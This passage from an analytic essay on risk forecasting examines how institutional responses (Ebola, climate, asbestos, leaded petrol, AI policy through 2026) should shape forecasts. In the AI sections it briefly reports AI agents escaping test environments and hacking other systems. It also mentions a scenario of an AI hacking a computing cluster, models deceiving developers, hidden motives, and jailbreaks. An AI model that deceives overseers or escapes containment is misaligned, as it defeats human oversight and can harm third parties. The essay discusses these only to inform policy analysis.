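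The remaining possibility is that the model was faulty. Meltzer and colleagues had checked its estimates against about two weeks of new data, and they were within 9% in both countries. They then extended the model almost five months beyond the data, although they advised that three months might be a more suitable limit. Over such a period, a small error in the growth rate produces a large error in the number of cases. If the 2,914 cases that the two countries had reported by the end of August doubled every 20 days, there would be about 400,000 by 20 January. Doubling every 25 days would give about 150,000, and every 30 days about 77,000.

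Other models were also too pessimistic. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* forecast no peak before the end of 2014, although new cases in Liberia peaked that autumn. *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia* is more revealing, because it gives results with and without extra hospital beds. The median forecast was 130,000 cases by the end of the year without more beds and 50,000 with about 1,700 more, so the beds reduced the forecast by a factor of 2.6. The lower figure is still six times the 8,000 or so cases that Liberia reported, and 2.5 times too high even if most cases went unreported, as CDC had first assumed. The remaining gap must be due to both changes in behaviour that the model missed and errors in the model itself.

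Whether the warning caused the response is a separate question. *Ebola in West Africa*, CDC's account of its own role, calls the projection key to the speed and scale of the American and global effort. It may well have been, but it came too late to explain why the epidemic began to decline in Liberia. CDC published the projection on 23 September. By the agency's own figures, weekly cases in Liberia had peaked in the middle of that month, and infections would have peaked a week or so earlier, because people catch Ebola before they fall ill. Nyenswah and colleagues put the peak in early October, which leaves slightly more time for the projection to have had an effect. Officials may have seen the numbers before they were published, but the United States had also announced its help by then. Of the 25 treatment units eventually built in Liberia, three never opened and many others were partly empty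 as the epidemic waned. The warning is more likely to have helped in Sierra Leone, where cases did not peak until November.

### Rescoring a forecast for what people actually did

The error in the Ebola forecasts is hard to explain, partly because nobody measured well how people's behaviour changed. Where such measurements exist, a researcher can put them into the original model in place of the forecaster's assumptions and see how much of the error disappears. Climate scientists have done this for projections of global warming.

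The economist McKitrick (2020) explains that a climate projection combines an estimate of how much *forcing* will rise with an estimate of how strongly temperature will respond to it. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. Its rise depends on future emissions, which modellers take from social and economic projections. A climate model can therefore represent the atmosphere correctly and still give the wrong temperature because people emitted more or less than expected.

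Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, examined 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007. They first compared projected and observed warming over time, and 10 of the 17 agreed with observations. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing:

warming per unit of forcing = change in temperature / change in forcing

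Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a rise in forcing of 1.5 watts per square metre, but forcing rose by only 1 watt and the planet warmed by 0.6°C. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the projected and observed warming were both 0.6°C per watt, so the whole error came from the assumed emissions. Hausfather's team found that 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations when judged by warming per watt.

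James Hansen's 1988 projection was among those that predicted too much warming, partly because it assumed higher emissions of CFCs and methane than actually occurred. The Montreal Protocol is the obvious reason for the difference in CFCs. Other differences may have nothing to do with climate policy, since an economic slump also lowers emissions. The adjustment for emissions shows how much of the error they caused, but showing how much of that was due to an institutional response requires the four kinds of evidence described above.

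The record should include both the score for the projection as published and the adjusted score for the model with the correct emissions. A good adjusted score does not erase the original error. A city that based its flood defences on the published projection still planned for too much warming.

The method works because scientists can estimate forcing largely without using the temperatures they want to explain. In their study of Ebola, Washington and Meltzer could not estimate the response independently of the outcome, because they used the number of cases to infer where patients were. If a researcher chooses the size of the response to fit the outcome, almost any model will look accurate.

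During the Covid-19 pandemic, American researchers prepared for this kind of scoring. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same sets of assumptions, such as how many people would be vaccinated. It published 14 rounds of projections. Researchers could then check how closely the assumptions had matched reality and judge the models only on the period in which the assumptions held.

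*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) found that the scenarios' assumptions held for an average of 22 weeks before a new variant of the virus invalidated them. During those periods, a combination of all the models was more reliable than any single one. But the models had errors of their own. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an earlier version of the evaluation, reports that ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained 79% under the most plausible scenarios. It describes this as near the target, but 21% of outcomes fell outside the ranges, about four times the intended 5%.

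Anyone using this method has to pick the scenario whose assumptions came closest to reality, because picking the one whose projected deaths came closest would hide the errors the method is meant to find. The hub's experience provides only limited evidence about institutional response, because the assumptions that failed were mainly about the virus, not about governments or the public.

A companion project, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, asked teams for forecasts one to four weeks ahead that took every possible change into account. Most models still relied on some assumption about policy and behaviour, and some teams left theirs unstated. A forecast with unstated assumptions is easy to score, but if it fails, nobody can rerun it with what people actually did, because nobody knows what the forecaster expected them to do.

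## How institutions respond to risks they know about

To predict how people will respond to a danger, a forecaster needs some idea of how they usually respond. It helps to look separately for attention, formal action and reduced risk. *Attention* means that officials, firms or voters know about a danger and talk about it. *Formal action* means a law, a treaty, an official order or a company's binding decision. *Reduced risk* means that harm has become less likely or less severe. Attention does not always lead to action, or action to safety. Britain, for example, had rules on asbestos dust for decades while workers went on breathing it in.

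### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe how little her report changed. In 1899, a London doctor saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories reportedly now took considerable trouble over dust. Nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

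In 1930 a government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules the following year. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the riskier work of people who used the products, such as insulation workers. The authorities brought two prosecutions under the rules in 37 years.

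Leaded petrol is a similar case. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that it would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognized the danger (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). He was right that society would be slow to respond. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not order a national reduction until 1973, and manufacturers then fought the order in court.

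| Hazard | Credible warning | First national rules | Later milestone | Years from warning to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1931 | Full ban in force, 1999 | 101 |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1925 | 1973 | Phase-out complete, 1995 | 70 |
| Mercury at Minamata, Japan | 1956 | None before 1968 | Factory stopped the process, 1968 | 12 |

The dates for Minamata, where a chemical factory poisoned people who ate fish from the bay, come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The 12 years don't really measure official response time, because the Japanese government accepted that the factory's mercury was the cause only after the company had stopped using the process that released it.

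The length of a delay also depends on what counts as effective action. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. If that counts as effective action, the delay was about 50 years rather than 70. The effect of restricting asbestos can't be measured that quickly, because the diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. British deaths were still rising when the ban came, even though imports had peaked decades earlier. The delay also depends on the country. The United States had the same early warning as Britain, but didn't announce a ban on its remaining uses of asbestos until March 2024, as reported in Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*

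None of these figures is a typical response time, because the European Environment Agency chose its cases from dangers that authorities had once treated as harmless. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* acknowledges that many of its contributors had also spent years fighting the hazard they described. Greenberg, for example, helped set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

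Even this collection contains some quick responses. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* counts five examples of precautionary action among 34 case studies. In three others, regulators acted promptly once doctors or victims had identified four to seven cases of harm. The causes were DES (a drug given to pregnant women), vinyl chloride (a chemical used to make plastic) and DBCP (a pesticide that damaged men's fertility). But this promptness is measured from when the victims were identified, and by then women had been taking DES for decades.

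A Dutch study for Greenpeace, which Gee and Greenberg cite, estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace was not neutral on the issue, and the figure depends on how quickly exposure would have fallen after an earlier ban. Still, the example shows why a late response can be worth a lot when harm builds up gradually, since it protects everyone who would have been exposed afterwards, whereas a late response is worth nothing when all the harm happens at once.

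### Votes for relief and for preparedness

Governments might neglect prevention partly because voters don't reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using the American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For about 3,100 counties, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending there over the previous three years on natural disaster relief and on preparedness. They compared each county with its own past and allowed for national swings, so a county's lasting political leanings can't explain the results.

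An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness spending. Counties that had received 1% more of this spending over the previous two presidential terms suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, as they measured it, so a 1% increase everywhere would have prevented about $49.4 million of damage. The increase would have cost $6.7 million, so each dollar would have saved $7.37 in a single cycle. They assumed that the benefit shrinks by about a third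 with each further four-year term, because equipment wears out and money has other uses. Adding up all the later terms gives a total of about $15.

Both figures are rough. Given the standard error of the underlying estimate, the saving in a single cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The figures are also averages over the projects that the government chose to fund. If it funded the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15 per dollar, so preparedness still saves several times what it costs.

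*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports two large national surveys in which most Americans supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who spent on prevention over those who spent on relief, and many brought up prevention before the interviewers mentioned it. People may give more public-spirited answers in a survey than at the polls, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention, and found that these passed as often as other measures.

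Healy and Malhotra cite an earlier survey in which the median respondent would have given 48% of a disaster budget to preparedness. Their own figures imply that the actual share was about 6%.

Both studies can be right, because a voter may want flood defences and never find out who paid for them. Healy and Malhotra found that relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore be rewarding money they receive personally, and spending on prevention rarely takes that form. Politicians also seem to misread the public. According to research that Gilens and colleagues cite, state legislators wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A forecaster therefore can't infer from public demand for protection alone that politicians expect to gain by providing it.

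### What lasts after a shock

A disaster can break a political deadlock. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Within 17 months, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which also phased out single-hulled tankers in American waters by 2015.

The *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a much larger spill. This time Congress passed no comprehensive law on drilling safety. The Interior Department issued detailed well-control rules in 2016, and the next administration relaxed them in 2019.

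*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares American policy after oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. Birkland found that organised groups accounted for much of the difference in policy response. Earthquake scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better preparation. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. After the accident at Three Mile Island, supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised, and much of the attention went to their existing dispute.

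Financial rules tend to weaken once a crisis has passed. The law professor John Coffee (2012) called this pattern a "regulatory sine curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. A crash angers the public and leads to strict rules. The public then loses interest, while the banks, which have the most to gain from looser rules, keep lobbying. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, two years after the financial crisis. In 2018 it raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets and so fell below the new threshold but above the old one, though stricter supervision might not have saved it.

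These cases suggest that a rule is more likely to last if someone prepared it before the shock and an organised group keeps defending it. It probably also helps if the rule changes something physical. A later government can easily relax an inspection schedule, but it is unlikely to make shipowners remove the second hull from a tanker. However, a handful of well-known American cases can't show how often shocks produce lasting rules, because few people study the shocks that changed nothing.

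### Schubert's conditions for failing to act

Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* lists five conditions under which people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster. He offered them as considerations and did not test them.

Institutions may fail to prevent harm because a disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react. The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink in 1912, yet its lifeboats left partly empty. Full boats would have saved several hundred more people, but there were places for only about half of those on board. British rules allowed this because officials had written them in the 1890s for much smaller ships and had not updated them in the years since. After the disaster, governments agreed that ships should carry lifeboat places for everyone. Whether a disaster is too fast to handle therefore depends on what institutions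 have prepared in advance as well as what they can improvise.

A slow disaster does not guarantee a response, as asbestos shows. Leaded petrol suggests that sudden harm can get a faster response than slow harm. In October 1924, five workers at a laboratory making the lead additive died within days of one another, some after violent hallucinations. New York State soon banned the sale of leaded petrol. A national rule to address the slow poisoning of children by exhaust fumes came half a century later.

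The evidence is strongest for Schubert's second condition, that the danger is hard to see. Asbestos killed people so long after exposure that each generation of managers could say conditions had since improved. In the 1980s, workers at British asbestos plants pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party. The workers asbestos had killed were missing from this sample, which is observer selection on a small scale. By contrast, a few cases were enough to reveal the dangers of DES and vinyl chloride, because they caused cancers so rare that doctors noticed them.

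A danger may also be visible without mattering much to voters. In 1981 the British government decided to reduce the lead in petrol but not to remove it. Over the next two years the Campaign for Lead-Free Air, which had a millionaire backer, publicised the evidence and lobbied politicians. When a royal commission recommended lead-free petrol in April 1983, with an election approaching, the government accepted within half an hour. This supports Schubert's condition, but Britain also needed the agreement of other European countries. West Germany agreed largely because the Germans were worried about dying forests and wanted catalytic converters to clean up exhaust fumes, and lead ruins the converters.

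General Motors had turned against lead in 1970 for the same reason. Some of the fall in children's blood lead was therefore a by-product of efforts to solve a different problem. A forecaster who credits all of it to the health warnings will overestimate how well such warnings work.

Schubert also listed conflict and free-riding, where each country leaves the effort to others. A country that cuts the lead in its petrol gets cleaner air for its own children, so it has a reason to act alone. West Germany made such cuts in 1972 and 1976, ahead of its neighbours. By contrast, most of the benefit from cutting carbon dioxide goes to other countries, and Schubert cited climate change as a case where free-riding is hard to overcome. The ozone treaty shows that governments can sometimes overcome it.

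The last condition is that the problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought. Britain's 1931 rules were meant to prevent asbestosis, which usually takes ten years or more of exposure. Around 1960, researchers linked asbestos to mesothelioma, which a few months of exposure could cause, even in people who only lived near a mine or factory. Britain still did not take cancer into account when it set a limit in 1969. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would still get asbestosis under that limit.

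The European Environment Agency puts organised opposition by the people who profit from a danger first among seven barriers to early action, but Schubert's list has no separate entry for it. For about four decades the lead industry funded nearly all research on leaded petrol. When a study commissioned by the directors of Turner Brothers, a British asbestos firm, found that long-serving workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, the directors tried to suppress it. The foreword to the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. If so, a forecaster should ask who would lose money if institutions acted, as well as whether the institutions can see the danger.

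### Barnett's case against an "inattentive humanity"

In November 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that many stories of AI catastrophe assume an "inattentive humanity", which either fails to notice the danger or does little about it. In one such story, by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, an AI hacks a large computing cluster and the public forgets about it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that harm from AI would frighten people more than an oil spill, because they understand oil spills and don't expect each one to lead to something worse, while AI is poorly understood and becomes more powerful every year.

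Barnett traced some of these stories to an older picture of how AI would arrive. In 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger, described a "brain in a box in a basement", a program that rapidly improves itself after a small team builds it. If AI arrived like that, governments would have nothing to react to until it was too late. Barnett thought this had become very unlikely. He expected companies to release steadily more capable systems over years, giving people time to study how those systems fail.

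He pointed to the events of 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, Congress held hearings, leading scientists publicly warned of extinction, and an open letter called for a pause. All this happened when AI had done relatively little harm, unlike the usual reaction, which follows a disaster. But the executive order was the only one of these events that involved action rather than attention.

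Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. The tests could include searching a model's inner workings for hidden motives, or altering those workings and then questioning the model. He did not claim that such tests would be foolproof, and he worried more about badly designed rules than about a lack of rules. As a warning, he cited a 1998 US copyright law that banned people from breaking digital locks even when the copying itself would have been legal.

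His forecast is about formal action, so it could come true without any reduction in risk. Its wide range also makes it hard to score. If no such rules exist by 2035, a forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36 and one of 90% gets 0.81.

### The response to AI up to December 2026

The executive order was the strongest evidence on Barnett's list, and it lasted less than 15 months. It required companies to report the results of safety tests on models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was formal action, but a new president could easily undo it because Congress had never written it into law.

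Some states acted instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law is a step towards the rules Barnett predicted, but it does not require companies to search for such deception with the methods he described. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

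The California law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The law's requirements for individual models may therefore not cover some of the most capable ones. Like the asbestos limit of 1969, the threshold may have been reasonable under an earlier understanding of the problem.

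The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, 2026). These powers took effect little more than three years after the scientists' warning of extinction, which is much faster than the response to asbestos. But the law was only partly a response to that warning, since the Commission had proposed it in 2021, and AI also changes much faster than asbestos did.

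The Commission's powers may soon face their first serious test. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026), some lawyers argue that the law exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Commission's strong powers over models on sale are much weaker for models still in the laboratory. The law is evidence of formal action, but it is too early to tell whether it has reduced any risk.

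*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023. The average score was slightly above 50%. On protecting model weights (the files a thief would need to copy a model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. However, the scores reflect only what companies disclosed, and a company may guard its weights well without publishing how. The low scores are therefore good evidence that outsiders can't verify the promises, but weaker evidence that companies broke them.

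In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that people who know the technology well are paying attention, but a request from inside an industry doesn't guarantee a quick response. In the 1830s the manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood, of the pottery family, asked the British government to extend its factory laws to his trade, partly because less scrupulous competitors were undercutting him. Other manufacturers objected, and the government took about 30 years to do it.

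Anthropic has gone beyond asking and slowed some of its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A company that holds back a product before anything has gone wrong doesn't fit Barnett's picture of an inattentive humanity. But Anthropic can reverse both decisions at any time, its smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The pause on releases may reduce risk more, because it keeps new models from people who might misuse them.

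Nobody can yet measure how much institutions' responses have changed the overall risk from AI. Doctors could check whether the rules on leaded petrol were working by testing children's blood, but no comparable test exists for the chance that people lose control of AI.

The midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress, are further evidence of attention to AI. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. But candidates campaigned mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and Congress could respond to those concerns with several AI laws without making a catastrophe less likely. Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favour AI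 safety did well and those funded by the industry did badly. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before the election, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

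## Building the expected response into a forecast

A reader who thinks Congress will probably pass a strong AI law in 2027 may want to lower a forecast of catastrophe. How far to lower it depends on how likely the law is, how much it would help, and whether the forecaster had already counted on it. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Find out what response the forecaster has already assumed.
2. Ask for the risk with and without specific, named measures.
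3. Estimate how likely those measures are to be in force in time.
4. Combine the answers.

If *s* is the chance that the measures will be in force, then

forecast = *s* × (risk with the measures) + (1 − *s*) × (risk without them)

This is the response part of the basic forecast formula, with specific, named measures replacing "adequate response". The measures have to be specific because nobody can estimate the chance of something vague, or check later whether it happened. For example, governments will almost certainly "do something about AI", but knowing this doesn't help estimate the risk.

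### What the forecaster has already counted

The commonest mistake is to skip the first step and lower a forecast for a response that is already in it.

Some forecasters state which safeguards they assume. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He put it at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI could coach many more science graduates through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack. He left additional safety measures out of the 1.0% so that decision-makers could judge what those measures would be worth. A reader can therefore lower the figure to account for new safeguards, but should not lower it again for existing defences such as the police, because Righetti's model already allows for these stopping some attackers.

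When the wording doesn't settle the matter, a reader can put two more questions to the forecaster. What would the risk be if she knew that no new rules would pass? And what would it be if she knew that strict rules would pass? Suppose her forecast is 5%, and she answers 8% without new rules and 2% with them. Her forecast lies halfway between the two answers, so she must think the rules are about 50% likely. In general,

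*s* = (risk without − forecast) / (risk without − risk with)

Allowing for institutional response can raise a forecast as well as lower it. A reader who agrees with her about how likely the rules are should keep her 5%, but one who thinks they are only 20% likely should raise it to 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 8% = 6.8%.

### Safeguards against an engineered epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked how likely people are to cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000. Respondents estimated this risk with and without named measures in place.

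| Circumstance | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes safeguards in which AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). Major economies would also require makers of custom DNA to screen their customers and orders.

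If these safeguards are 50% likely, the forecast is

0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 1.25% = 0.83%

If they are only 20% likely, it is 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 1.08%.

Both results still assume that AI has already made influenza that easy to synthesise. The experts' unconditional forecast for 2028 is 0.3%, which must be a weighted average of the risk with such AI and the risk without it. Even if the risk without it were zero, the chance of such AI by 2028 could be at most 0.3/1.25, or 24%, and most of the experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The 0.83% is therefore the risk for 2028 only if such AI exists by then. Lowering the 0.3% because safeguards are likely would count them twice, since the experts should already have allowed for safeguards in an unconditional forecast.

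The 1.25% may have the same problem. The institute's summary doesn't state whether the experts were to assume that the two safeguards were absent or to allow for whatever safeguards they expected. If they gave the safeguards a 50% chance, 1.25% is already the combined figure, and the risk without safeguards is 2.1%, because 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 2.1% = 1.25%. A reader who combines the numbers again and gets 0.83% would then be correcting for the safeguards twice and understating the risk by a third.

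Combining group medians is also only an approximation, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.5%, 1.25% and 10%, and the risk with safeguards at 0.4%, 0.1% and 3%, in the same order. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the survey, and giving each a 50% weight yields 0.83%. But combining each expert's answers in the same way gives 0.45%, 0.68% and 6.5%, with a median of 0.68%. It is better to combine each person's answers first and then take the median.

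The forecast should use the probability that the safeguards will be in place if the AI capability exists. A legislature that has just learned that half the population could make influenza with a chatbot's help will be more willing to regulate DNA companies than one that hasn't. The forecast should also account for how the two safeguards depend on each other. Suppose the AI companies' measures are 60% likely and the screening law is 50% likely. If they were independent, both would be in place 30% of the time. If the screening law passes only where the companies have also acted, both are in place 50% of the time. Ignoring the benefit of having only one safeguard, the forecast is 1.0% in the first case and 0.83% in the second.

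The risk given that a law passes can also differ from the risk that passing the law would produce. A town that has just built a flood wall probably floods, so a forecaster who hears about the wall might raise her estimate of flooding even though the wall helps. A forecast should use the conditional probability, but someone deciding whether to build the wall needs to know its effect. Williams and colleagues partly avoided this problem by fixing the AI capability in both questions, so the experts had less reason to infer from the safeguards that the danger had grown. If the gap of 0.85 percentage points is the safeguards' effect, they would save at least 850 lives a year on average, because the epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people.

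Conditional forecasts also need checking. The experts put the risk at 1.5%, about five times their baseline forecast, if, by early 2026, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Later that year, Parry and colleagues surveyed a panel that had not yet learned the result of the laboratory trial with novices. The panel's median forecast was 0.3% for a slightly broader event. The comparison is weak evidence because the surveys were separate and some panel members may not have heard about o3, but it suggests that people may revise their forecasts less than they say they will.

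The surveys agree well on another point. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if half of the novices in a repeat of the trial completed the core laboratory tasks, and the median answer was 1.3%.

### Business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations"

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also asked experts to estimate risks with and without a response, but described the response only vaguely. Their much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. They estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years.

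They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed specifically at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10% in the first scenario and five in the second. They put all 24 at 5% or higher in both. The table shows four of the five risks the experts rated most severe.

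| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI with its own goals.

The 21.5% is a warning about what could happen without pragmatic mitigations, and the 12% is a forecast conditional on them. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely each scenario was, so readers have to supply those probabilities. If pragmatic mitigations are 50% likely, the forecast for dangerous capabilities is about 17%, and if they are 20% likely, it is 19.6%. The study reports means, which combine exactly when everyone uses the same value of *s*, so the problem with medians doesn't arise here.

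But it is hard to choose *s* for a scenario this vague. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description brief, fearing that a detail such as a share of national income would sway the answers without meaning much to anyone. They acknowledge that the experts may have had different policies in mind. People will still disagree in 2030 about whether a country's efforts on AI were pragmatic, whereas anyone will be able to look up whether it requires DNA companies to screen orders.

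"Business as usual" meant the practices of autumn 2025, so it is also out of date. Since then New York has enacted a law on advanced AI, the European Commission has gained its powers over AI models, and Anthropic has paused some releases. The experts may have counted the European powers as existing practice, because the law behind them had already passed, but they almost certainly didn't count Anthropic's pause. A reader who starts from 21.5% in December 2026 should therefore adjust for these changes before adjusting for any that might follow.

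The gap between the columns is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves. The experts were specialists in AI risk, many of them volunteers, who rated only the risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The gap is still hard to interpret, because a risk that starts at 21.5% has more room to fall than one that starts at 10%.

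No one can combine the 18 risks into a single figure either, because they overlap heavily. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and competition between companies would make both more likely. If the risks were independent and each were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but the overlap rules out that calculation.

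### Whether the response comes in time

A measure lowers the risk only if institutions' response time is shorter than the warning time. Response time is how long institutions need to recognise a danger, decide on a measure and put it into effect. Warning time runs from the first widely accepted sign of the danger until the harm becomes unavoidable.

A simple model gives the chance of that. Suppose institutions are equally likely to complete their response in any month, however long they have been working on it. Response times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and the chance of acting within a warning time *w* is

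1 − *e*^(−*w*/*m*)

where *m* is the mean response time. With a mean of 24 months, the chance of completing the response is about 4% in each month. The last column of the table uses this chance as *s* in the example of the engineered epidemic, on the assumption that governments and companies would adopt both safeguards eventually.

| Warning time | Chance of acting in time | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
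|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 1.06% |
| 12 months | 39% | 0.92% |
| 24 months | 63% | 0.71% |
| 60 months | 92% | 0.47% |

The 24-month mean delay is only an illustration. Documented delays range from months to a century, and an average of them leaves out institutions that never respond. A forecaster should choose a mean that suits the type of measure, because a company can change its own release policy within days, while a treaty takes years.

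The exponential model overstates the chance of a very fast response, since even a determined legislature needs time to draft a law and vote on it. If no response can take effect in the first six months but the mean is still 24 months, the chance of acting within 12 months falls from 39% to 28%. With 60 months of warning, the chance rises slightly, from 92% to 95%.

Uncertainty about the warning time also lowers the chance of acting in time. Suppose the warning is equally likely to be 12 or 60 months. For the average of 36 months, the model gives a 78% chance of acting in time. But the chance is 39% with 12 months and 92% with 60, so the correct figure is their average, 66%. Using the average warning time makes the forecast too optimistic because shortening the warning from 36 months to 12 lowers the chance more than lengthening it to 60 raises it.

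Some people think the warning time for advanced AI is now very short. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that in a substantial share of the scenarios where the leading company hasn't worked out how to align its AI, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. With a mean response time of 24 months, the chance of a response that soon would be 22–39%. Jurkovic recommends appealing to the AI companies and California's government, and turning to Congress or the president only after a major incident, which amounts to looking for institutions with shorter response times. His estimate is unusually short and only one person's, but the advice makes sense for any danger with little warning.

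### What a six-week delay achieves

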